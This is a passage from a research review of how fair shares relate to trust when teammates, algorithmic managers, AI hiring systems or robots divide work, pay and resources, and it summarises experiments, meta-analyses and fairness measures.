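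There is less evidence on harmony. *Team-based rewards in computer-mediated groups* reports an experiment with 32 groups of three students who had to reach a consensus by computer. Some groups divided a bonus equally, some divided it by contribution, and the control groups received none. Members were more satisfied with equal shares on average, as Deutsch would expect. But both kinds of bonus made communication more cooperative than in the control groups, so dividing by contribution didn't obviously harm harmony. With only about 11 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Satisfaction with pay is also different from trust in teammates.

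Two experiments did measure trust, but they compared cooperative with competitive rewards. Ferrin and Dirks (2003), in *The Use of Rewards to Increase and Decrease Trust*, gave people a problem to solve under cooperative, competitive or mixed rewards, and varied how much they trusted each other at the start. The rewards influenced trust. Ferrin and Dirks had expected this because people tend to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. Someone whose partner withholds information may conclude that the partner is selfish, even if the reward scheme encourages everyone to withhold it. A competitive scheme could therefore damage trust between teammates even if they all consider it fair.

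In *Incentive Design and Trust*, pairs earned money either in a tournament or through a team incentive, then played a trust game with the total they had earned. The incentive's effect on trust depended on how well participants had done relative to their partners. A single average for "trust in the team" could therefore hide opposite reactions from the stronger and the weaker partner.

None of these experiments divides the same team bonus equally in some teams and by contribution in others, then measures how much the members trust one another. Surveys can't easily fill the gap, because the usual distributive justice scale measures only whether rewards match contributions. Including teams whose members are happy to share everything equally would weaken the scale's correlation with trust. Researchers need to ask members which rule they consider right before asking whether the division followed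 it.

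## Software and AI systems that assign work, pay or ratings

People seem to care about fairness when software makes decisions about them, much as they do when a manager decides. On average, though, they think algorithmic decisions are somewhat less fair than human ones and trust them less. Most experiments measure only this average difference, and there is much less evidence on whether a fair share raises trust in a machine as much as in a supervisor.

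The share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, according to surveys cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). Uber and Upwork already rely entirely on algorithms to supervise workers and match them with clients, according to *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (Moritz, 2025).

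### Two views of machines as allocators

One view is that people apply the same fairness rules to any allocator. It builds on the idea that people treat computers much as they treat other people, which researchers call "computers are social actors". *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) mentions a possible reason, that the human brain has not evolved fast enough to keep up with computers. If this view is right, Ben, the nurse with the night shifts, would ask the same questions about a scheduling program as about Ruth, such as whether it shares out the nights fairly and whether he can object.

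The opposing view is that people judge machines by different standards. Ben can't suspect a program of liking Ana more than him, so he may accept a roster from it that he would resent from Ruth. But he may expect a program never to miscount his shifts, and stop trusting it after one mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A program that counts only hours and dates also can't take into account that Ben's mother is sick. These differences can work for or against a machine, so this view doesn't imply that people always prefer a human.

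A regression shows what would have to differ:

$$T = a + bF + cM + dFM$$

$T$ is trust and $F$ is perceived fairness, both in standard deviations. $M$ is 1 for a machine and 0 for a human. Suppose that $b$ is 0.45, $c$ is −0.40 and $d$ is 0. People then trust the machine less, but fairness matters as much as it does with a human. If $d$ is −0.25 instead, an extra standard deviation of fairness adds 0.45 to trust in a human and 0.20 to trust in a machine. Whether the link between fairness and trust carries over to machines depends on $d$, but comparing average trust in machines and humans gives almost no information about $d$.

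Ötting and Maier (2018) ran an early test of an interaction like this in *The importance of procedural justice in human-machine interactions*. They varied whether a procedure was fair and whether a human, a robot or a computer made the decision. In both studies, procedural fairness affected employees' attitudes and behaviour, and the effect did not differ detectably between decision-makers. This supports the first view, but only for procedural fairness. They measured reactions such as job satisfaction and counterproductive behaviour, which are related to trust but not the same. They could also have missed a modest difference between decision-makers, because an experiment needs far more people to detect a difference between two effects than to detect one effect.

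### What fairness and trustworthiness mean for a machine

If the hospital replaces Ruth's roster with a scheduling program, Ben can ask each question about fairness or trustworthiness of both the program and the hospital that bought it and chose its settings.

| | The program | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive justice | Does it share out nights and mornings fairly? | Did managers choose the right rule, such as equal nights for everyone? |
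| Procedural justice | Does it apply the rule consistently, using accurate records? | Can staff object and get a mistake corrected? |
| Interpersonal justice | Are its messages polite? | Do managers still treat staff with respect? |
| Informational justice | Does it display the real reason for a shift? | Did managers explain honestly why they introduced it? |
| Ability | Can it produce a workable roster? | Can managers tell when it goes wrong? |
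| Benevolence | No clear meaning | Did managers want to help staff, or only to save money? |
| Integrity | Does it follow the published rules? | Do managers keep their promises about how they will use it? |

The idea of benevolence applies poorly to a program, and integrity applies only in a limited sense. Yu's (2025) meta-analysis of 104 articles, in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, is consistent with this. Trust in AI had a corrected correlation of 0.70 with perceived ability, but only 0.27 with benevolence and 0.20 with integrity. In Colquitt and Rodell's second survey, by contrast, trust in a supervisor correlated with integrity at 0.84 even before correction.

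That contrast looks like good evidence for the second view, but it may exaggerate the difference. The figures for AI come from only 8, 6 and 12 studies respectively. Yu's review also covers chatbots, automated vehicles and diagnostic tools, none of which divides anything among people. Someone whose pay depends on a system has more reason to worry about whether it follows the rules than someone who wants a correct diagnosis, who mainly needs the system to be competent.

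Yu reports average correlations between trust in AI and 30 possible influences on it, from transparency to the user's age. Perceived fairness isn't one of them, so the review has no figure to compare with the correlation of 0.45 between distributive justice and trust in a supervisor.

Researchers also disagree about what trust in a machine is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that definitions of trust were often incomplete or missing. Some researchers measure trust as a belief that the system is competent and reliable, which is closer to perceived ability than to a willingness to be vulnerable.

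### How machines compare with human decision-makers

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of how people react to personnel decisions made by algorithms and by humans. It combined 53 studies with a total of 24,578 people. In a typical study, everyone read the same scenario, such as a job application, but some learned that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a human had. Negative correlations in the table mean that people reacted worse to the algorithm.

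| Reaction | Samples | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 21 | 5,619 | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | 1,069 | −0.13 | −0.25 to −0.01 |
| Overall fairness | 33 | 14,109 | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.05 |
| Justice (all dimensions) | 29 | 7,015 | −0.17 | −0.23 to −0.10 |
| Procedural justice | 26 | 6,191 | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.07 |
| Interactional justice | 12 | 2,993 | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.11 |

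With groups of equal size, a correlation of −0.20 corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with a human decision-maker would report more trust than a randomly chosen person with an algorithm about 61 per cent of the time. Based on the variation Moritz reports within and between studies, about 80 per cent of the true effects on trust should lie between −0.52 and 0.12, and about one in five should favour the algorithm.

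Lower perceived fairness may not explain all of the gap in trust. If it did, the correlation for trust should equal the correlation for justice multiplied by the correlation between justice and trust. With the 2013 figure of 0.65 for procedural justice and trust in a supervisor, the product is −0.17 × 0.65, or −0.11. The actual correlation is stronger, at −0.20, so there may be another cause, such as doubts about whether a machine can judge people. But −0.11 is inside the confidence interval, so the difference could be due to chance.

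People reacted much less negatively when the algorithm only advised a human. The average correlation for reactions to the system, such as trust and fairness, was −0.16 when the algorithm made the decision and −0.04 when it supported a human decision. Reactions did not differ significantly between scenarios that mentioned "AI", an "algorithm" or "automation".

The main weakness of this meta-analysis for research on fair shares is that it has no separate result for distributive justice. Moritz also lists payroll among the tasks that researchers have neglected. Some newer experiments measure distributive justice. In *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises*, Fousiani, Cremer and colleagues (2026) surveyed two groups of employees (258 and 248 people) about an imaginary algorithmic manager that broke a promise. They compared different kinds of promise and more or less humanlike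 managers, but did not compare an algorithmic manager with a human one.

The average gap is slightly smaller in research on consumers. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 effects and 76,142 people, compared with about 0.26 in the personnel studies (converted from the overall correlation of −0.13). Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the aversion is changing rapidly and often depends on how researchers study it, so older experiments may be a poor guide to how employees react now.

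### Which tasks people accept from a machine

In one of the first experiments, people's judgements of algorithms seemed to depend on the kind of task. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked people online about four managerial decisions, some requiring mechanical skills and others human skills. For mechanical tasks such as assigning work or scheduling, people judged algorithms and humans about equally fair and trustworthy. They credited the algorithm's efficiency and objectivity, and the manager's authority. For tasks that needed human skills, people thought the manager fairer. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, explains that they doubted an algorithm had the necessary intuition and judgement.

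Moritz and colleagues found no such difference between tasks. The average correlations were −0.17 for interviews, −0.15 for screening applicants and −0.18 for career development. This doesn't contradict Lee, because all three tasks involve judging people. Moritz and colleagues suggest the tasks may have been too similar.

Newman, Fast and Harmon argued in 2020 that people distrust algorithms because they see them as reducing a person to a few measurable qualities and ignoring context. An employer that uses an algorithm to remove bias from promotions could therefore still seem unfair to an employee whose unusual circumstances no longer count. Similarly, software that sets bonuses might credit an employee with 50 hours on a project without recording that she spent ten of them fixing a colleague's mistake.

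A much larger meta-analysis, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), had similar results across 163 studies and more than 80,000 people. On average, people preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than a human and that the decision didn't need to be personal. Otherwise, they preferred the human. Employees should therefore be more willing to accept software that assigns identical parcels to sort than software that decides who deserves a promotion. Field experiments in warehouses by Bai and colleagues (2020) fit this prediction, because workers reacted better to assignments from an algorithm than from a person.

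In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied a real allocation of presentation and project topics among students at a German university. They randomly assigned 39 courses to different versions of the procedure. Students entered their preferences online. Some lecturers announced that an AI would allocate the topics, while others said they would do it themselves and paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. The same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. The analysis included 329 of the 614 students, and most of the others dropped out because they had already taken part in another course.

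The label made no clear difference. On a five-point scale, distributive fairness averaged 3.72 with the supposed AI and 3.76 with the lecturer. The overall fairness results were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one, and the trust results were nearly four times as likely.

The conclusion is less certain for trust than for fairness. Trust averaged 3.84 with the AI and 4.07 with the lecturer, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction as in the meta-analysis. A simple confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.48 points, and accounting for the grouping of students into courses would widen it. The experiment therefore can't rule out a gap as large as the average one in personnel research. The students also had much less at stake than someone waiting to hear about a job.

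### Good news and bad news

Students who rated their topic more favourably also thought the allocation fairer and trusted the decision-maker more, and their topic ratings predicted these reactions far better than the label did. Outcome favourability could therefore make fairness and trust correlate even if neither affects the other. Esch and colleagues measured favourability afterwards and did not vary it, so mood could also have influenced all of a student's answers.

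In six experiments with more than 2,500 business students and working adults, participants thought an unfavorable decision was fairer when an AI had made it than when a person had. They thought a favorable decision was fair whoever had made it. The researchers describe the experiments in an account published by HKUST (2026), a university in Hong Kong. Participants imagined a dispute at work with a bonus or promotion at stake, for example because a colleague had taken credit for their work. *For me or against me?*, the academic paper on these experiments, attributes the difference to the belief that AI is unemotional. An employee might suspect a human decision-maker of holding a grudge but has no reason to suspect a program of one. Reminding participants that AI can be biased reduced the difference.

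Consumers show a related pattern. In eleven studies, *Thumbs Up or Down* found that people were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a human, while their reactions to rejections differed less. They more easily saw an acceptance as a sign of their own merit when a human had chosen them. In both sets of experiments, machines compared better with humans when the outcome was bad. Esch and colleagues found no such pattern, but they did not deliberately give any students a very bad result.

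People's general opinions of machines can also differ from their reactions to a particular decision. The 2021 systematic review cites a survey in which 54 per cent of respondents thought AI would make fairer decisions than a human, and 33 per cent thought the opposite. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports that 60 per cent of participants in an experiment preferred an AI to redistribute earnings, but participants then rated the AI's decisions as less fair and less satisfying. An employer that polls its staff before introducing a system may therefore overestimate how well they will receive its decisions.

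### Explanations, voice and appeal

People tend to trust AI systems more when the systems are explainable, but the association is modest. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. Yu found a corrected correlation of 0.26 between transparency and trust across 66 studies. The 2013 review of organisational justice found a higher correlation, 0.65, between informational justice and trust in a supervisor.

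Much of this difference may come from the method. In 61 of Yu's 66 studies, experimenters decided how much the system revealed, and the average correlation between transparency and trust was 0.25. In the other five, participants rated both transparency and trust, as employees do in surveys about supervisors, and the correlation was 0.47. Those five studies included only 659 people, so the higher figure is uncertain. But the comparison is a reason not to conclude that honest explanations build trust in humans much more than in machines.

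Explanations can also fail to remove distrust. Esch and colleagues cite a 2016 study by René Kizilcec in which students still distrusted a grading algorithm after receiving detailed information about it, if their grades differed from what they had expected. A technical explanation may accurately describe how a program combines 40 variables without telling an employee what she could have done differently.

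Wang and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on appeal. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. Each system had a random combination of features, so the effect of each feature is easy to separate.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
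| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants chose systems with human review about 58 per cent of the time and systems without it about 42 per cent, a difference of 15.6 points. Having a human make the final decision mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

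The experiment also tested why applicants want an appeal. Out of 100 qualified applicants, a system wrongly rejects 30 at the highest error rate and 10 at the lowest, so a perfect appeal would reverse three times as many wrongful rejections at the highest rate. If applicants valued an appeal only as a way to correct errors, they should have valued it more in the less accurate systems, but its value hardly changed. Wang and colleagues could rule out any change larger than 3 percentage points, which suggests that applicants value an appeal partly for its own sake. People seem to value having a say in front of a human authority in the same way. But applicants weren't told how often an appeal succeeds, so they may have had no reason to think it would reverse any rejections.

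According to the 2021 systematic review, people also thought an algorithm fairer if they had some control over its outcome. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Ben might accept his other night shifts more readily if he could swap just one a month.

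Respect is harder to build into software. In the meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues, algorithms and humans differ more on interactional justice than on any other kind of justice. *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?* (Schlicker, Langer and colleagues, 2021) compared human and automated scheduling decisions in health care and varied the explanations people received. Esch and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people rate human decision-makers higher on interpersonal fairness because humans can express empathy.

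These findings do not show that voice or appeal raises trust in a machine. Wang and colleagues asked people which system they would choose, and a person may choose the better of two systems without trusting either. An applicant may even want an appeal because she distrusts the system.

### The system or the employer

A program doesn't choose its own rules, so employees have reason to hold the employer responsible as well. *Governing algorithms, empowering people* argues that employees' trust in workplace AI depends partly on how fairly and openly they think the employer governs it. Ben might trust the scheduling program to count his shifts but not trust the hospital, because he suspects the hospital set the program to save money on night staff.

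Moritz and colleagues found that using an algorithm also affects opinions of the employer. Algorithm use had a correlation of −0.16 with how attractive the organisation seemed as an employer and −0.12 with the intention to pursue a job there. These figures are only indirect evidence about trust, because people can find an employer unattractive for other reasons.

Adding a human decision-maker may repair the system's reputation more than the employer's.

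| Reactions to | Algorithm decides | Algorithm supports a human |
|---|---|---|
| The system | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| The employer | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The difference is statistically significant in the first row but not in the second. A possible explanation is that applicants see even partial use of AI as a sign that a company doesn't want to spend time on them. But Moritz advises caution with these figures because, for reactions to the employer, studies that randomly assigned people to scenarios had significantly different results from those that didn't.

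In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that the profile of the person who intervened in an algorithmic decision affected how fair the decision seemed and how much ability, benevolence and integrity people saw in that person. Perceived ability and integrity accounted for the effect on fairness. This agrees with the evidence from supervisors that beliefs about someone's trustworthiness can shape judgements of fairness, so an employer probably gains little by having an unqualified clerk approve every result.

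On gig platforms, workers can hardly separate the system from the company, because the algorithm is most of what they see of the company. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time*, a 2026 review, suggests that inconsistent results, unexplained changes and limited appeals may make workers question whether the platform's decisions are legitimate. Similarly, in the 2013 review, distributive justice predicted trust in the supervisor about equally well whether the questions about justice concerned the supervisor or the organisation. A program that gives workers an unfair share could therefore lower their trust in the company behind it, but researchers would need to ask about both the program and the company to find out.

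### Whether the trust is deserved

A system can seem fair without being fair by any outside standard. In the university experiment, the same algorithm allocated topics in every course, but students who liked their topic thought the process fairer. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants believed that an AI manager had evaluated their performance and rewarded the best player, until the researchers told them at the end that the selection was random. An employee who never sees anyone else's scores would have similar difficulty telling whether a system rewards performance.

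People who believe a machine is neutral can miss its bias. Esch and colleagues mention COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and disproportionately labelled Black defendants as high-risk. On gig platforms, an algorithm may apply the same formula to everyone and still treat some workers unfairly because the customer ratings it uses reflect prejudice. People tend to think bad news is fairer when it comes from an AI than from a human, so they may also be less likely to challenge an AI's mistake.

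People who trust an AI more can even perform worse. Across four studies with 1,218 people, Yu found a corrected correlation of −0.38 between trust in AI and performance. Four studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but trust would lower performance if it led people to follow wrong advice. Atf and Lewis accordingly argue that developers should aim for systems that deserve trust, not only systems that people trust.

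In computer science, formal fairness means meeting a measurable standard, such as equal error rates for men and women. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) develops a framework for connecting such standards with people's perceptions. Perceived and formal fairness can easily differ because formal standards usually concern groups, while each person sees only a few decisions.

An audit can reveal bias that individual applicants could easily miss. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 30 per cent of qualified women. If five qualified women apply independently, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7 to the fifth power) that none is rejected, in which case they may well conclude that the system works. If one is rejected, she can't tell whether the system is biased or she was unlucky. An auditor who checked 500 qualified applicants of each sex would expect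 to find about 50 wrongly rejected men and 150 wrongly rejected women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a bias audit did less than any other feature to persuade applicants to choose a system.

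## Robots that divide resources among teammates

People judge a robot less fair when it gives them a smaller share than a teammate, and an unequal division can also make teammates less satisfied with each other. Most experiments didn't measure trust in the robot. In the two that did, people trusted the robot less when it divided resources more unequally, but weaknesses in both experiments leave the size of the effect uncertain.

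Houston Claure, a robotics researcher at Cornell and later at Yale, led four of the main studies. The resources in these experiments are small, such as turns in a computer game, wooden blocks, or help shooting alien spaceships.

### A robot that learns who is better

Suppose a factory robot brings parts to two workers who assemble engines. One worker is faster, but the robot doesn't know which. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns something about a machine by putting a coin in it, but that coin could have gone into a better machine. For the robot, each part is a coin and each successful assembly is a payout.

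A standard method for such problems gives every worker a score before each turn:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{r}_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is worker $i$'s average success so far, $n_i$ is the number of parts that worker has received, and $T$ is the total number of parts. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the worker receives more parts. The robot gives the next part to the worker with the highest score. A worker who has received few parts therefore occasionally gets another chance, but the weaker worker's share shrinks over a long task.

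Claure and colleagues add a guaranteed minimum share, $v$. The robot first gives each worker one part. It then divides the rest of the task into blocks of $1/v$ turns, reserves one turn in each block for each worker, and uses the scores to fill the remaining turns. With two workers and a guarantee of 25 per cent, a block has four turns. The first is reserved for one worker and the third for the other, while the second and fourth go to whoever has the higher score. With a guarantee of 33 per cent, one turn in three is assigned by score. With 50 per cent, every turn is reserved, so the robot alternates between the workers.

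The guarantee applies throughout the task, not just at the end. After $t$ turns, each worker has received a share of at least $v - 1/t$, so a worker with a 25 per cent guarantee has received at least 20 per cent of the parts after 20 turns. Claure and colleagues also describe a version that uses a lottery instead of reserved turns. With two workers and a 25 per cent guarantee, the robot follows the scores half the time and otherwise picks a worker at random. Each worker can expect at least a quarter of the parts, but may by chance wait a long time for one.

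### What the guarantee costs

Suppose the stronger team member succeeds with 80 per cent of parts and the weaker one with 50 per cent, and the robot has 100 parts to hand out. If the robot knows who is stronger, it should give the weaker member only the guaranteed minimum.

| Parts guaranteed to the weaker member | Parts for the stronger member | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
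| 25 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 65 |

Each part that moves to the weaker member costs 0.3 successes, so an equal division costs 15 successes out of 80.

A guarantee reduces the expected successes less when the robot has to learn who is stronger, because such a robot gives the weaker member some parts anyway. With the formula above and no guarantee, the two members' scores balance when the weaker one has had about 28 of the 100 parts. The team can then expect about 72 successes, and guaranteeing 25 parts would hardly change that number. Claure and colleagues saw something similar in pilot games, where turns were divided much the same way with no guarantee as with a 25 per cent guarantee. They therefore left the version without a guarantee out of their experiment.

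They also prove a limit on the robot's regret, which is how far it falls short of a robot told from the start which teammate is better. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns. But the comparison robot must meet the same guarantee, so regret doesn't include the successes lost to fairness. In the example with 25 guaranteed parts, regret is measured against 72.5 successes, not 80. The limit is also loose, and with these success rates it only becomes informative after roughly 1,800 parts.

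### The guarantee and trust

To find out how people react, Claure and colleagues recruited 290 people online to play a cooperative version of Tetris for $1 each, and analysed the answers of 282. Two strangers shared a board and tried to get the highest team score. The researchers told them that a robot would decide who controlled the pieces, but software made the decisions. Each game had 30 turns of seven pieces, and the guarantee was 25, 33 or 50 per cent.

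Afterwards, players rated how fair the division was and answered one question about how much they trusted the system to make good decisions about distributing the pieces. The question measures confidence in the system's competence more than willingness to be vulnerable to it.

Among the weaker players in each pair, trust was higher with a guarantee of 33 per cent than with 25 per cent (p = 0.037). Trust was also higher with 50 per cent than with 25 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). The effect is small, since the size of the guarantee explains about 4 per cent of the variance in the weaker players' trust. The paper reports p = 0.025 for the overall test, but the published test statistic corresponds to p = 0.045, so the evidence is a little weaker than reported.

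The guarantee had no significant effect on how fair people thought the division was, so the experiment doesn't show that weaker players lost trust because they felt unfairly treated. They may just have disliked waiting. Because the goal was a high team score, some players accepted that the better one should play more, although one wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair". Within the 25 per cent version, however, weaker players rated their own share lower than stronger players rated theirs (3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale).

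The researchers classed players as "weaker" based on their scores in the game itself. Someone who gets few turns has less practice, so the robot's division of turns may have affected who was classed as weaker.

Equal turns did not lower the team's score. The median score was slightly higher with larger guarantees, perhaps because weaker players tried less hard when they seldom got to play. The example with 100 parts excludes this possibility by assuming that a worker's success rate doesn't depend on how many parts the worker gets.

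### Effects on teammates

A robot can also affect how the people in a team feel about each other. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) asked 62 pairs of people to build a tower from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm handed out the blocks one at a time, and the partners could not share them. In some pairs it gave each partner 10 blocks, and in others it gave one partner 13 and the other 7. The researchers told the pairs that the robot gave each block to whoever could help the team most at that moment, but they controlled the robot and had fixed the order in advance.

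Pairs with unequal shares were less satisfied with their relationship than pairs with equal shares, averaging 5.65 against 6.16 on a seven-point scale. The difference is 0.73 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 1.24), which means that a randomly chosen pair with equal shares would be more satisfied than one with unequal shares about 70 per cent of the time. Tower height did not differ significantly between the two groups.

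In one pair, a woman held out her hand for the next block, but the robot gave it to her partner. The robot had no face or voice and had only picked up the block and put it down, yet she pulled her hand back with a tense expression. Her partner looked embarrassed, and then they smiled at each other.

The satisfaction scale included a question about whether the activity made people trust their partner, but the paper doesn't report a separate result for it, and the study didn't measure trust in the robot. Money may also explain part of the effect, because everyone answered the questions after receiving a bonus, which was $4 each for equal pairs and $6 and $2 for unequal ones. Dividing the money in proportion to the blocks would have given $5.20 and $2.80, so the pay was more unequal than the blocks. The researchers averaged the two partners' answers, so the result doesn't show whether the dissatisfaction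 came from the person with seven blocks.

Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, did separate the partners. They recruited 232 people online for another cooperative Tetris game and gave each player 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the blocks. They chose who got the larger share at random, not by skill. Half the pairs believed that another person was handing out the blocks and half that an AI was, though an algorithm always did it. The table shows the average ratings of fairness, on five-point scales, and closeness, on seven-point scales.

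| | 10% of blocks | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive justice | 2.81 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| Procedural justice | 2.80 | 3.41 | 3.47 |
| Closeness to the allocator | 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Closeness to the other player | 2.73 | 3.57 | 3.47 |

Players who got 10 per cent of the blocks felt less fairly treated and more distant from both the allocator and their partner. Those who got 90 per cent rated the distribution about as fair as those who got half did. These ratings show none of the unease that Adams expected overpaid people to feel. Many players may not have noticed how unequal the division was, since those with 90 per cent of the blocks thought on average that they had 70 per cent, and those with 10 per cent thought they had 24 per cent.

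Whether people thought a human or an AI allocated the blocks made no detectable difference to perceived fairness. Receiving half the blocks instead of a tenth raised perceived distributive justice by 0.85 points in both cases. The margin of error on the difference between the two effects is about 0.37 points, so the effect could still be over 40 per cent larger or smaller with a human than with an AI. The result fits both the view that people judge machines and humans by the same rules and Lee's finding that they accept algorithms for mechanical tasks. Players with many blocks did seem to rate their partner's dominance differently depending on the allocator, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

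The unequal teams scored 896 points on average and the equal teams 548. The player who got the larger share was chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to better players getting more turns. Perhaps a player with most of the turns could follow a single plan. In the earlier Tetris experiment, the weaker player kept control for seven pieces at a time, which may be why sharing lowered scores less there.

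### Measures of a fair division

A robot can take fairness into account only if its designers express fairness as a number. Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, proposed three measures after an experiment in which 30 people each sorted objects with a robot. These compare how many tasks each team member does, how many of those tasks suit their strengths, and how many tasks of each type they do. The robot was good at arithmetic and slower at moving objects. People rated it 27 per cent fairer when it also moved objects than when it did only arithmetic. The study measured only fairness, and the robot shared the work with a person rather than dividing work between people.

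Chang, Trafton and colleagues, in *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, extended the measures to a robot with two human teammates in 2021 and added one for the robot's time:

$$E_{w} = \frac{C_1 - C_2}{A} \qquad E_{c} = \frac{S_1}{M_1} - \frac{S_2}{M_2} \qquad E_{time} = \frac{t_1 - t_2}{t_1 + t_2}$$

$C$ is the number of tasks a person completes, and $A$ is the average number of tasks per team member. $S$ is the number of tasks a person completes out of the $M$ available tasks that person is best at. $t$ is how long the robot works on the same kind of task as that person. In each case, zero means equal.

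In their example, Chris, Pat and a robot prepare a restaurant by moving six boxes, vacuuming six rugs and cutting six bunches of flowers. Chris is best at moving boxes and Pat at cutting flowers. If each does six tasks, the workload is equal. But if the robot moves three boxes, Chris can move only three and has to do three other tasks, while Pat cuts all six bunches. Then $E_c$ is 3/6 − 6/6, or −0.5. If the robot never works on the same kind of task as Pat, $E_{time}$ is 1.

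Chang and colleagues showed 95 people one-minute animations of such teams. People rated the robot's use of its time at 5.59 out of 7 when it divided its time equally and 4.17 when it worked only alongside Chris. They also rated its use of time lower when skilled work was divided unequally (4.51) than when it was divided equally (5.33). The researchers call this effect "bleed-over", and it resembles the overlap between kinds of justice in employee surveys.

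Help from a robot can seem unfair. One viewer said that by moving boxes, the robot had robbed Chris of the chance to do what he was good at. But the viewers were outsiders with nothing at stake, and the robot chose only its own tasks. This experiment, too, measured fairness, not trust.

### Balancing fairness and efficiency

Team members may judge an allocation differently from outsiders. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, using a simulated robot that assigned work in a virtual bakery. Participants decorated cookies either with whole letters, which was easy, or by filling in small squares, which was slow. Some themes were more appealing than others, such as a favourite football team rather than its rival. Participants believed their teammate was a person in the next room, but it was software.

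One algorithm assigned tasks purely for efficiency, while a second, fair algorithm tried to equalise how much each person got to use their skills and do the work they liked. The fair algorithm was much fairer than the first, by its own measure, in only 7,072 of 500,000 simulated teams (1.4 per cent). Chang and colleagues designed the software teammate so that participants would be in teams of this kind, where the choice of algorithm should matter most.

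The six participants in the first test rated the fair algorithm at 3.33 out of 7 for overall fairness and the efficient one at 2.67. The measure had predicted a rating of 7 for the fair algorithm. Teams also decorated fewer cookies with the fair algorithm, about 19 instead of 25. Equalising the use of skills gave the most skilled person fewer chances to use their skills, and these participants wanted more of them.

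The researchers therefore replaced equality with a version of Adams's ratio:

$$F_E = \frac{\sum_j p_{1j}\,n_{1j}}{\sum_j c_{1j}} - \frac{\sum_j p_{2j}\,n_{2j}}{\sum_j c_{2j}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ likes task $j$, $n_{ij}$ is how often that person does it, and $c_{ij}$ is how good they are at it. The measure treats enjoyable work as the outcome and skill as the input. If one person's skills add up to 1.2 and the other's to 0.8, enjoyment scores of 6 and 4 would make the division fair, since the ratio of enjoyment to skill is 5 for both. The new algorithm gave efficiency a weight of 70 per cent and this equity measure 30 per cent.

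This version of equity is strange because every extra task adds to a person's outcomes, so someone who does more work counts as better rewarded. That makes sense in a game where people want to play. But in a warehouse with fixed wages, an extra task is usually a burden, and the formula would treat the most overworked employee as the best rewarded.

Seven people tried the new algorithm and the efficient one.

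| | Efficient algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fairness (out of 7) | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fairness in respecting preferences (out of 7) | 3.71 | 5.14 |
| Rounds on the participant's best task (out of 8) | 8.00 | 4.43 |
| Rounds on the teammate's best task (out of 8) | 0.00 | 3.57 |
| Cookies completed by the team | 16.30 | 14.45 |

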